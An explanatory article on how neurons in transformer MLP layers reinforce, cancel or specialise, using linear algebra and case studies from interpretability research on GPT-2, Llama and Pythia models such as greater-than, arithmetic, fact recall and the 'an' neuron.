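# How groups of neurons in transformer MLP layers combine, cancel and specialise in their outputs

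## How do thousands of neurons add up to one layer output?

A transformer is the neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It splits text into pieces, turns each piece into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer contains a multilayer perceptron, or MLP (many papers call it a feed-forward network), with thousands of simple units called neurons. Each neuron has a fixed vector, which it scales by an amount that depends on the input. The MLP's output is the sum of these scaled vectors, and it is added to the model's running state. According to *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (Knittel and Pfister, 2026), MLPs typically hold two-thirds of a transformer's parameters.

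Because the layer's output is a sum, one neuron's effect depends on what the others add at the same time. Interpretability researchers describe neurons as reinforcing one another, cancelling or specialising, but these terms are ambiguous. For example, whether two neurons "cancel" can depend on how we measure it. Most of this ambiguity comes from elementary linear algebra.

### Tokens and the residual stream

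A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it looks up an embedding, a vector of d numbers. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every attention block and MLP adds its output. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much neuron-level research, has d = 768 and twelve layers. In each layer, an attention block first adds information from earlier positions to the stream. The MLP then processes each position separately and adds its own output.

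After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token.

Blocks only add to the residual stream, so a layer removes something an earlier layer put there by adding its negative.

### What one neuron contributes

Call the MLP's input h. Neuron i has reading weights wᵢ and a bias βᵢ, which together determine its activation aᵢ, and an output vector vᵢ with d coordinates. For an ordinary MLP:

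aᵢ = GELU(wᵢ · h + βᵢ)

MLP output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ + b

The dot in wᵢ · h is the dot product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. It is positive when two vectors point broadly the same way, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they oppose each other. Σᵢ means "add over all neurons", and b is a constant bias vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the same sum without the biases, which some recent models drop.

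Training fixes each neuron's output vector, vᵢ, and only its activation, aᵢ, changes from token to token, so its contribution, aᵢvᵢ, always lies on the same line through the origin. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 such lines per layer. The sum could be rewritten in terms of other vectors, but neurons are not an entirely arbitrary choice of unit. The activation function acts on each neuron's value separately, which, as Ferrando and colleagues point out, makes individual neurons more likely to mean something on their own.

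GPT-2's activation function is GELU, the Gaussian error linear unit, and *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) gives the GPT-2 layer in this plain form. GELU(z) = z × Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z. Large positive inputs pass through almost unchanged (3 becomes 2.996), and strongly negative ones almost vanish (−3 becomes −0.004). In between, the curve dips below zero. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) gives the derivative, which is zero at the curve's lowest point, near z = −0.75, where GELU is about −0.17. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) notes that the older function ReLU differs by outputting exactly zero for every negative input. So a GPT-2 neuron that looks "off" often still adds a small negative multiple of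 its output vector.

The input h is a normalised copy of the residual stream. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the d coordinates, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. Llama 2 and many other models use a variant, RMSNorm, that skips the mean. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains that every step except the division can be folded into neighbouring weights. The model has to compute σ afresh for every token, from the whole stream. Doubling the stream leaves the normalised direction unchanged, but a very large contribution from one component raises σ and so shrinks everything else in the stream as later layers receive it. Within a single MLP, the sum above remains exact because normalisation affects the neurons' activations, not how their outputs are added.

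### Gated neurons can add or subtract

Most recent open models use a gated MLP. In the common version, SwiGLU, each neuron has two sets of reading weights, a gate gᵢ and a linear input wᵢ, and its activation is a product:

aᵢ = Swish(gᵢ · h) × (wᵢ · h)

Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) has much the same shape as GELU, including a shallow negative dip. The output is still Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, but aᵢ can now be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. For example, if the gate value is 3, Swish gives about 2.86. If the linear input is 2, the activation is about 5.7 and the neuron adds 5.7 times its output vector. If the linear input is −2, the neuron subtracts the same amount. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out this property in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. They also note that when the gate value is weakly negative, Swish is too, so the activation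 has the opposite sign to the linear input. Of the twelve models they examined, the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Yi models use SwiGLU, and the Gemma models use a version with GELU in place of Swish.

This affects how far results from GPT-2 carry over to gated models. Strong activations in GPT-2 are always positive, so two neurons with opposed output vectors oppose each other whenever both are strongly active. In gated models, strong activations can have either sign, so two such neurons can cancel on one token and reinforce each other on the next.

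### The reinforcement ratio

Write cᵢ for the contribution aᵢvᵢ, and leave out the constant b. The squared length of a vector is its dot product with itself, so multiplying out the sum gives

|Σᵢ cᵢ|² = Σᵢ |cᵢ|² + 2 Σ (cᵢ · cⱼ), with the last sum taken over all pairs i < j.

It is the school formula (p + q)² = p² + q² + 2pq with more terms. All the cooperation and opposition sits in the pairwise dot products. Dividing the left side by the first term on the right yields the reinforcement ratio:

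R = |Σᵢ cᵢ|² / Σᵢ |cᵢ|²

If the pairwise terms sum to zero, R is 1. When R is above 1, the contributions reinforce each other on balance, up to a maximum of N when all N contributions are identical. When R is below 1, they cancel on balance, and at 0 they cancel completely. The name is a convenient label for some plain linear algebra, not a standard index in the field.

*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) defines a closely related measure for sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that re-express a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The paper splits the average squared length of such a sum into the same two parts, and calls a pairwise term constructive if it is positive and destructive if it is negative. It then divides the pairwise total by the squared length of the whole sum to get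 a net interference, I. If R is also computed from averages over the data, then R = 1/(1 − I).

Two cautions from their analysis apply equally to R. First, large positive and large negative terms can offset each other, so R can be near 1 even when there is a great deal of interaction. Second, the sign doesn't show whether the interaction is helpful or harmful. On some tokens the model may need a short output, in which case opposing contributions are useful.

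Costa and Tolooshams also factor each average pairwise term into the overlap of the two directions, how often both are active, and the typical product of their sizes when they are. Two neurons with exactly opposite output vectors cancel nothing if they are never active on the same token. Comparing output weights is common and takes little compute, but it only finds pairs that might reinforce or cancel each other.

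Some output vectors must overlap, because a 768-dimensional space has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions and each MLP in GPT-2 Small has four times that many output vectors. Models may also use overlap to represent more features than there are dimensions, where a feature is a property of the text, such as its language or topic. This is called superposition. The features' directions overlap slightly, which works as long as few features are active at once, because two overlapping features interfere only when both are active.

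### Why a short sum does not prove cancellation

The length of a layer's output is always much less than the summed lengths of its neurons' contributions. This difference mostly reflects the number of neurons, so it is weak evidence of cancellation.

Suppose N contributions all have length ℓ and unrelated directions, so that the pairwise terms average out to zero. The squared length of their sum is then about Nℓ², and its length is about √N × ℓ. The individual lengths add up to N × ℓ, so the net length is about 1/√N of that total, or 1.8 per cent when N = 3,072. More than 98 per cent of the total length seems to have disappeared, even though no neuron tends to oppose any other. R is 1 in this case because its denominator adds squared lengths instead of lengths.

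The same square root appears wherever many unrelated signed terms are added. *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory* (2026) describes an example in associative memories, an older kind of network that stores patterns and retrieves them from partial cues. It contrasts a bound that adds up magnitudes with the actual interference, which grows only with the square root of the number of stored patterns. The paper calls this effect "sign cancellations", which is a legitimate usage, but here "cancel" is reserved for contributions that oppose one another more than unrelated ones would.

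R can differ from 1 by chance, so a measured value needs a baseline for comparison. If contributions have equal length and are scattered evenly over all directions in 768 dimensions, R on a single token varies around 1 with a standard deviation of √(2/768), or about 0.05. Real output vectors are not scattered evenly, and real contributions differ widely in length. A better baseline uses the model's own contributions, for instance by adding up those that the same neurons made on different, unrelated tokens.

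Small negative GELU activations can also add up. If 2,500 neurons each have an activation of −0.1 and their output vectors are unrelated and of length 1, their combined output has a length of about 0.1 × √2,500 = 5. This matches the output of a single such neuron with an activation of 5. The sum is longer if the vectors share a common direction. Treating all weakly negative activations as zero can therefore discard a significant part of the layer's output.

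### Cancelling along which direction, and against what?

R combines all directions into one number, which can hide important differences between them. For example, the contributions (3, 0), (−2, 1) and (0, 1) add up to (1, 2), whose squared length is 5. Their separate squared lengths are 9, 5 and 1, which add up to 15. So R = 5/15, or one third, and the contributions cancel overall. The pairwise dot products are −6, 0 and 1, which add up to −5 and give the same squared length, since 15 + 2 × (−5) = 5.

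Measuring the same contributions along particular directions gives a less uniform picture.

| Contribution | Along (1, 0) | Along (0, 1) | Along the sum (1, 2) | At right angles to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 1.34 | −2.68 |
| (−2, 1) | −2 | 1 | 0 | 2.24 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Total | 1 | 2 | 2.24 | 0 |

The second contribution cancels most of the first along (1, 0), but no contributions oppose each other along (0, 1). If later computation depends only on the (0, 1) direction, the low R comes entirely from cancellation along (1, 0), which has no effect on that computation.

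We can also measure each neuron's contribution along the direction of the layer's own output. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *RACE*, a method for ranking neurons that they tried on models including Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The projections add up exactly to the length of the output, and the parts perpendicular to the output add up to zero, as in the last two columns above. A highly active neuron can therefore contribute little to the net output if other neurons cancel most of what it adds. Because the projections add up to a length, their total is positive for every layer whose output is not zero. A finding that neurons "on balance agree with their layer" is true of all such layers, so only the distribution of projections across neurons is informative.

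Whether neurons appear to cancel or reinforce one another can depend on the baseline. So far the baseline has been zero, so each contribution counts in full, however predictable it is. Suppose instead that the first neuron adds (3, 0) on every token, and that the other two average out to zero over many texts. The first neuron then acts as a constant bias. Measured as departures from their averages, the contributions on this token are (0, 0), (−2, 1) and (0, 1). They add up to (−2, 2), and R = 8/6, or 1.33, so the same neurons now reinforce one another. Both calculations are correct. Using zero as the baseline describes the whole output, while using averages describes what is special about this token, which is often closer to what a researcher wants to know. Knittel and Pfister use averages as their baseline when they mask a neuron's inputs to test which ones it needs.

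R also depends on how the sum is divided into parts. Splitting (0, 1) into (5, 1) and (−5, 0) leaves the sum unchanged but lowers R from 0.33 to 0.08. Something similar happens in a small image classifier, where *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) traces one neuron's effect along every separate path through the later layers. The effects mostly have the same sign when they are grouped by the neurons of the next layer, but the individual paths carry much larger positive and negative effects that cancel to the same total.

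A claim that neurons cancel is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a direction and a baseline, and also the unit if that is not a single neuron.

### From contributions to words, and what the shortcut misses

For a language model the obvious directions to choose are those of the output vocabulary. The unembedding holds one vector uₜ for each token t, and the logit of t is the dot product of uₜ with the normalised final stream. Since the stream is a sum, the logit is a sum too, with one term for every component that ever added to it. Direct logit attribution reads off these terms. For neuron i and token t the term is

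aᵢ × (vᵢ · uₜ) / σ

where σ is the final normalisation's standard deviation on that token, held fixed at its actual value, and uₜ absorbs the other steps of the normalisation. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) applies the same recipe to whole MLP layers; the terms, over all layers and the embedding, add up to the final logit.

Whether neurons reinforce or cancel each other depends on the token. In the two-dimensional example, the three neurons add 0, 1 and 1 to the logit of a token with the unembedding vector (0, 1), but they add 3, −2 and 0 to the logit of a token with the vector (1, 0), where the first two partly cancel. Only differences between logits affect the output probabilities, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. Researchers therefore often measure how much each neuron contributes to the difference between two candidate tokens' logits instead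 of to a single logit.

Holding σ fixed introduces an error. Baroni and colleagues compared direct logit attribution with the true direct effect, which they measured by subtracting a component's output from the final stream and rerunning the normalisation. For the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 text sequences, the two differed on average by 49 per cent of the size of the true effect. In a version of the model fine-tuned to work without dividing by σ, the error was zero. They measured heads rather than MLP neurons, so the 49 per cent figure does not apply directly to neurons. However, some neurons act mainly by changing σ, and direct logit attribution misses most of their effect.

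A larger problem is that direct logit attribution ignores what happens to a contribution between its layer and the unembedding. Later layers read it, respond to it and sometimes remove it. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model. Six of the eight attention heads in the third layer add the negative of what one head in the first layer had added, and together they typically erase about 91 per cent of it. Direct logit attribution still shows the early head raising the logits of certain tokens, such as "bottom" as the next word after a sentence about a cupboard's top shelf. This attribution hardly changed when Janiak and colleagues fed that head unrelated text instead, so the head had not used the prompt to choose the word.

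Direct attribution can also understate a neuron's importance. Wang and colleagues point out that a neuron in a middle layer may produce something that later layers need and transform, even though its output vector barely overlaps with the right answer's unembedding vector. Its direct attribution is then close to zero, although the prediction depends on it. Finding such effects requires an intervention such as ablation, which replaces a component's activation and then runs the rest of the model.

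Only the final normalisation and the unembedding follow the last MLP layer, so its neurons have no indirect effects through later layers. Apart from the error in σ, direct logit attribution therefore fully accounts for each neuron's effect on the next-token scores.

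## Does one neuron decide a layer's prediction, or do many?

For each possible next token, the contributions of a layer's neurons add up to one score. One strong neuron may give a token the highest score, or many weaker ones may each raise its score a little. Researchers have found both, but the second is more common.

### Comparing a layer's top token with its neurons' top tokens

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied WikiLM, a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on a collection of Wikipedia articles called WikiText-103. They treat each neuron as an entry in a memory. Its reading weights are a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and its output vector is the value that the layer retrieves when the key responds. Annotators read the 25 passages that most activated each of 160 neurons and found at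 least one recognisable pattern for every neuron, such as text about television shows or passages ending in a time range. Researchers still describe the layer this way, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

Each neuron's output vector has a top token, the one that gets the highest score when we project the vector onto the vocabulary. WikiLM uses ReLU, so its activations are never negative, and a larger activation scales all of a neuron's scores without changing their order. The layer's summed output also has a top token. Geva and colleagues took 4,000 passages that the model had not seen in training and counted how often the layer's top token matched none of its neurons' top tokens. This happened in at least about 68 per cent of cases in each of the 16 layers. On a typical passage, 10 to 50 per cent of a layer's neurons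 were active, or roughly 400 to 2,000 neurons.

When the scores from several neurons are added together, the token with the highest total can easily be one that no single neuron ranks first. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the score of "cat" and 2.5 to "dog", while another adds 3 to "tree" and 2.5 to "dog". Then "dog" has the highest total, 5, although neither neuron ranks it first.

That example needed only two neurons, so we can't infer from the 68 per cent figure how many neurons a typical prediction takes. The figure does rule out that a layer usually outputs a single neuron's top token. The comparison is biased in both directions. The neurons' top tokens can cover at most 4,096 of the 267,744 words in this model's vocabulary, so when the layer's top token is a rare word, it will seldom match any of them. But a match counts even if the matching neuron is inactive on that passage, so the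 share of matches (32 per cent at most) overstates how often one neuron decides the prediction.

The projection is also less reliable in early layers. Geva and colleagues checked whether each neuron's top token matched the next word in the passage that activated the neuron most. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. From layer 11 the match rate rose to as much as 3.5 per cent, which is low but far above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance. The mismatch between layers' and neurons' predictions is therefore more informative in the upper layers, where the output vectors are more clearly connected to next words.

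When a neuron's prediction matched the layer's, the predicted token was a common function word such as "the" or "of" in 60 per cent of cases, and the passage had fewer than five tokens in 43 per cent. Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons may store very frequent patterns, which would not require combining the outputs of several neurons.

### Do layers promote the winner or eliminate its rivals?

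A layer's top token need not become the model's top token, because the layer's output is added to a residual stream that already has its own top token. In WikiLM, adding the MLP output usually left the stream's top token unchanged. When it did change, the new top token was rarely the layer's own and usually a third token. One conjecture in the 2020 paper was that the layer acts as a veto, lowering the score of the stream's top token so that another token overtakes it.

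Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, tested this by splitting the layer's output into single contributions, which they call sub-updates. Let x be the stream before the layer acts and uₜ the unembedding vector of token t. If we leave out the final normalisation, adding neuron i's contribution changes the probability of t as follows:

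p(t) ∝ exp(x · uₜ) × exp(aᵢvᵢ · uₜ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and is used because the softmax rescales the values to add up to 1. Contributions that add in the logits therefore multiply in the probabilities. If a neuron adds 1 to a token's logit, it multiplies that token's odds against an unaffected token by about 2.7, and two such neurons multiply them by about 7.4. A positive score raises these odds and a negative score lowers them.

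They ran 2,000 examples from WikiText-103 through WikiLM and a 24-layer GPT-2, picked the ten neurons with the longest contributions in each layer, and looked at two kinds of event. In a "saturation" event, an MLP moves the model's eventual prediction into first place, where it stays. In an "elimination" event, an MLP lowers the rank of the current top token, and they used the largest such drop in each example. The table gives the average scores that the ten neurons assigned to the promoted or eliminated token.

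| Model and event | Highest of the ten | Mean of the ten | Lowest of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, eventual winner takes the lead | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2, leader falls | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| WikiLM, eventual winner takes the lead | 1.2 | below 0.01 | −0.8 |
| WikiLM, leader falls | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

Geva and colleagues conclude that layers work mainly by promoting tokens. The GPT-2 figures support this fairly well. A mean score of 1.3 over ten neurons adds 13 logits to the winning token, whereas a leading token that loses its place gets about 1 in total from its ten, so it seems to fall because other tokens rise past it. The WikiLM figures are weaker evidence, because the ten neurons' scores nearly balance out even for winners and the argument rests on the highest single score. Some neurons also push strongly against GPT-2's winners, for which the lowest of the ten scores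 averages −4.9.

The pattern fails in the last two layers of this GPT-2 and the last three of WikiLM, where some of the longest contributions sharply lower the leading token's score. Geva and colleagues traced these extreme scores to small clusters of similar output vectors, 1.7 per cent of the total in GPT-2 and 1.1 per cent in WikiLM. The clusters are active mostly on inputs of three tokens or fewer, or where the next token is easy to guess. Some of them promote very unlikely tokens, which may not change the order of the leading candidates.

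A layer's output is also easier to interpret when it is split into individual neurons' output vectors. Excluding stop words and punctuation, annotators could connect 36.7 per cent of the top tokens of these vectors in 12-layer GPT-2 to a recognisable concept, compared with 11.8 per cent for whole layer outputs. According to the paper, combinations of output vectors may still have meanings that the single vectors lack. To find those meanings, researchers have to start from a task and work out which neurons' outputs add up to its answer.

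### Greater-than: a moving threshold from fixed parts

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The next two digits should be above 32. Across 10,000 such sentences, the total probability of valid end years exceeded that of invalid ones by 81.7 percentage points on average.

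They used path patching to find the responsible components. They changed the start year to one ending in 01, recomputed a single component's output from the changed sentence, and sent that output along one chosen route, such as straight to the logits, while the rest of the model still processed the original sentence. A component that had raised the scores of years above 32 now raised the scores of years above 01, which weakened the model's preference for valid years. The last four MLPs (8 to 11, counting from 0) had the strongest direct effects, and several attention heads pass the start year to them. These components form a circuit, a subset of the model that is enough to perform the task.

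They then patched each of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10 on its own. Most had almost no effect, and none of the important ones computed greater-than. No single neuron could, because its activation only scales a fixed profile of end years up or down. Greater-than needs a profile whose shape changes with the start year, because the step from low to high has to come after 32 for one sentence and after 60 for another.

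Several neurons with fixed output profiles can together produce a step that moves with the start year. Suppose the only possible end years are 20, 40 and 60. One neuron always raises 60, another raises 40 but is active only for start years below 40, and a third raises 20 but is active only for start years below 20. For a start year of 10, their sum raises all three end years. For 30 it raises 40 and 60, and for 50 only 60.

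The neurons in GPT-2 Small are messier than this. The fourth most important one favours later years whatever the start year is. The tenth lowers the logits of all end years when the start year falls in the last decade or so of the century, where few valid answers remain. Hanna and colleagues describe the sum of the top ten as an imperfect greater-than, and the sum of the top 100 or 200 gives a sharper version. They also patched the ten as a group and got the same result as from adding up their separate effects. Direct effects on the logits should add up this way because neurons in one MLP do not feed into each other, but the result confirms that the final normalisation did not distort the sum much.

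How many neurons the task needs depends on the measure. A single neuron that always raises the probability of 99 would do well on the first measure, which rewards probability on valid end years, because 99 is valid for every start year in the test. Hanna and colleagues therefore also measured how much the probability rises from the year just before the start year to the year just after it, and found an average rise of 6 percentage points. A constant preference for late years can't produce this rise at the right place for each start year, so the model needs a combination of neurons to produce it.

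The same components also operate in contexts where they should not. Given a sentence saying that a war ended in a certain year and started in the year "17…", GPT-2 Small still predicts a start year later than the end year.

### Arithmetic: many rough rules that overlap on the answer

A larger model does arithmetic in a similar way. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, 2024) studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in Llama 3 8B, a 32-layer model that represents every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token. They kept only prompts that the model answers correctly and replaced activations with those from a different arithmetic problem to see which components mattered. The MLPs in the second half of the network mattered most at the "=" sign. A simple classifier can predict the answer from the residual stream at that position with high accuracy, but only from layer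 16 onwards. They found similar results in Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

Keeping the 200 most important neurons in each of these MLPs and setting the rest to their average activations was enough for the model to answer correctly. Roughly 45 per cent of the important neurons for each of the four operations are important only for that operation.

Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. Neuron 12439 in layer 24, for instance, is strongly active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its output vector raises the tokens for numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to the operands, such as when the first number is even. No single rule of this kind is precise enough to give the answer, but several together can narrow it down. Suppose one neuron raises every number from 150 to 180, another every number from 140 to 160, and a third every number ending in 8. Only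 158, the correct answer to the example, is raised by all three. Because the wrong answers receive fewer contributions, they don't have to cancel exactly, as they do in some small networks trained on modular addition.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". For each operation, they compared the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers (3,200 in total) with a list of rule types, and 91 per cent fitted at least one type. A neuron counted as fitting if its most activating prompts overlapped enough with the prompts the rule covers. They had drawn up the list by looking at activation patterns, so the 91 per cent partly reflects how well they could describe what they saw. The ablations are stronger evidence because they test whether the rules matter for the answers.

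One ablation set all neurons of a given type to zero. Accuracy on the prompts that the rule covers fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95 per cent, and it fell less on other prompts. We would expect a partial drop if several other rules still support the right answer. Another ablation removed, for each prompt, neurons whose rules applied to that prompt. Accuracy fell much further than when the same number of neurons with irrelevant rules were removed. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

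Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons contributed slightly less in total to the right answer's logit. This suggests that the size of the contributions matters more than the number of neurons that make them, although with only 100 prompts and a slight difference, the evidence is weak. The study's findings may not carry over to models that split numbers into single digits, which could use a procedure closer to written arithmetic.

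### Recalling a fact: different sources for the type and the answer

Different kinds of component can also contribute to the same sum. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) gave Pythia-2.8B prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They call a model's method additive if it meets three conditions. First, several components must each directly raise the right answer's score. Second, their effects across the vocabulary must differ in kind, which excludes copies that would add confidence but no new information. Third, the components together must favour the right answer even where single components favour something else.

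They illustrate this with a network that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and the network subtracts a constant 1.5. The total is 0.5 for 6, −0.5 for 4 and −1.5 for 5. Only multiples of 6 get a positive total, because either part alone adds too little to outweigh the constant.

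"Summing Up the Facts" uses direct logit attribution to identify four sources of the answer when Pythia-2.8B recalls a fact. Some attention heads attend to the subject and raise the logits of things connected with it, such as "Italy" or "Rome" for the Colosseum. They do this even when the question is about something else, so one of them still raises "basketball" on a prompt asking for Michael Jordan's country. Other heads attend to the relation and raise many countries, whatever the subject. A third group of heads does both. Finally, the MLPs at the last token raise many answers of the right type. After "plays the sport of", for example, they raise many sports by amounts that hardly change from one athlete to the next, and they do not favour the right sport. The correct answer comes out ahead because it is both connected with the subject and of the right type.

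This result gives MLPs a smaller role in the answer than they have in arithmetic, but it covers only the final position. Chughtai and colleagues build on earlier evidence that MLPs at the subject's tokens add facts about the subject, which attention heads then pick up. They also measured whole MLP outputs rather than single neurons. They expect each neuron to raise a narrower set of answers but didn't test this, and the paper gives no evidence on whether a few "knowledge neurons" hold a given fact. Direct logit attribution may also miss indirect routes to the answer.

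### The "an" neuron

Sometimes one neuron accounts for most of a layer's contribution to a prediction. In 2023 a team at a hackathon studied how GPT-2 Large chooses "an" over "a", a choice that depends on a word the model has not produced yet. They wrote a prompt about picking fruit, for which the model gave "an" a probability of 64 per cent. When they replaced "apple" with "lemon", the model preferred "a". They then reran the lemon version, replacing its activations one at a time with those from the apple version.

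Restoring neuron 892 in layer 31 recovered 50 per cent of the difference between the two prompts, measured as the logit of "an" minus the logit of "a". Restoring the layer's whole MLP recovered 49 per cent. On this measure, the combined effect of the layer's other 5,119 neurons is slightly negative, though their separate effects could be large and cancel out.

Two further checks suggest that the neuron matters beyond this prompt. Its output vector has a far larger dot product with the vector for "an" than any other neuron's does. On 10 million tokens of varied text, "an" was the model's top prediction more often as the neuron's activation increased, and always at the highest activations.

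One reader of the write-up noted that layer 31 appeared to add about 1.5 to the logit difference between "an" and "a", while the neuron seemed to account for only 0.4, and asked where the other 1.1 came from. The team replied that the two figures are on different scales. The 1.5 is in logits, on the apple prompt alone, while the neuron's 0.4 is a fraction of the difference between the two prompts. The neuron can therefore account for all of the layer's response to swapping the fruit without accounting for everything the layer adds to "an".

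Another reader questioned the dot product as a measure of how strongly a neuron favours a token. With ReLU, doubling a neuron's output vector and halving its input weights and bias leaves its contribution unchanged. This holds only roughly for GPT-2's GELU, but we still can't learn much from the length of an output vector without knowing how active the neuron gets. The reader suggested using the angle between the vectors, which ignores length. The team preferred the dot product because a neuron's effect on the logit also depends on length, but agreed that they had not looked closely at the input weights. Multiplying the dot product by the neuron's activation gives its actual contribution and avoids the problem, but the activation has to be measured on text.

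A third reader asked whether the researchers had tried many word pairs and reported the one that worked, and they replied that it was the first they had tried. The "an" result is still hard to generalise from. The same search for a "though" neuron found one that also promotes "however", and its activity predicted the model's choice of "though" much less well than the "an" neuron's activity predicted "an". The "an" case also fits the pattern in WikiLM, where the tokens that matched a single neuron's top-ranked token were mostly common function words.

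### How few neurons are enough?

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of neurons that controls a behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B. Their main task was subject–verb agreement, where the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and "like" to "likes" after "The athlete that the managers". They measured this preference as the difference between the two verb forms' logits.

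They estimated each neuron's importance by taking the change in its activation when the subject switches between singular and plural, and multiplying it by the gradient, which is the rate at which the score responds to that activation. Gradients can be unreliable in deep networks, so they computed them in a simplified copy of the model that holds its nonlinear steps at the values they take on the given input. They picked the top neurons on 300 sentence pairs and tested them in the original model on 40 new pairs, in two ways:

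- Faithfulness: keep the chosen neurons, set all the others to their average activations, and see how much of the score remains. A value of 1 means all of it.
- Completeness: set the chosen neurons to their averages and keep the others. A value of 0 means that the remaining neurons can't make the choice without them.

About 100 neurons were enough to control the behaviour, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. Arora and colleagues argue that neurons looked worse in earlier comparisons because those comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output, where the contributions of all the neurons are mixed. Circuits built from those coordinates were about 100 times larger. In a second study, on the chat version of the model, they used questions that need an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the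 state a city is in. They found small sets of neurons for single steps, such as getting from city to state, and could change the answer by altering those neurons.

The table compares the counts from these cases with the total number of MLP neurons in each model. GPT-2 Small has 36,864, GPT-2 Large has 184,320, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models have 458,752 each.

| Model and task | Neurons | Share of the layers searched | Share of all MLP neurons |
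|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, "an" or "a" (half the effect) | 1 | 0.02% | 0.0005% |
| GPT-2 Small, greater-than (imperfect) | 10 | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| GPT-2 Small, greater-than (sharper) | 100–200 | 3–7% | 0.3–0.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, one arithmetic operation | 3,200 | about 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, subject–verb agreement | about 200 | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The last figure is an upper limit. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token position, so 200 entries may represent fewer than 200 different neurons. A six-token sentence has about 2.75 million such entries, so 200 is about 0.007 per cent of them.

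The tasks in the table require the model to narrow down its options by different amounts, so the table doesn't show a trend towards fewer neurons in newer models. Agreement is a choice between two forms of one verb. Neurons that help to establish that a verb comes next, or which verb it is, raise the logits of both forms about equally, so the logit difference leaves them out. Chughtai and colleagues criticise earlier circuit research in general for using measures that compare two candidates, because these hide how the model narrowed the field to those two. In arithmetic, the model has to choose one number out of a thousand, and the neuron count is 16 times higher.

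In both Llama studies, the circuit is also "enough" only in a restricted sense, because the neurons outside it stay at their average activations and still add a constant vector to the residual stream. The 200 neurons carry what distinguishes a singular sentence from a plural one, while the other neurons supply what the sentences have in common.

The fact that a few neurons can change a model's output does not show that they normally determine it. In the 2022 study, Geva and colleagues held the activations of ten GPT-2 neurons that promote words such as "safe" and "thank" at 3, a fairly high value. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5 to 30.8 per cent, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. Those ten are only 0.01 per cent of the model's neurons, but the experiment measured their effect when forced on, and their usual influence may be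 much smaller.

A small circuit can also give the wrong explanation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* trains models with most of their weights at zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. Researchers can then prune the model down to a small part that performs a task. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reports several signs that the pruned circuits do not work the way the full model does, and it warns against judging circuits only by their size and task performance. The completeness test makes this problem less likely for the agreement result. If the full model had a different way of choosing the verb, it should have kept working when Arora and colleagues set the 200 neurons to their averages, and it mostly did not.

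## How can unwanted parts cancel while the wanted part adds up?

When Llama 3 8B does arithmetic, wrong answers lose mainly because fewer neurons support them. In some small networks, by contrast, each neuron adds large unwanted patterns to the answer scores along with a small useful one. Across neurons, the unwanted patterns cancel while the useful ones add up.

The task is addition modulo a prime number p, which means adding a and b, dividing by p and keeping the remainder. With p = 113, for example, 100 + 50 gives 37. The network receives a and b and produces a logit for each possible answer c from 0 to p − 1.

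### Turning addition into a wave with one peak

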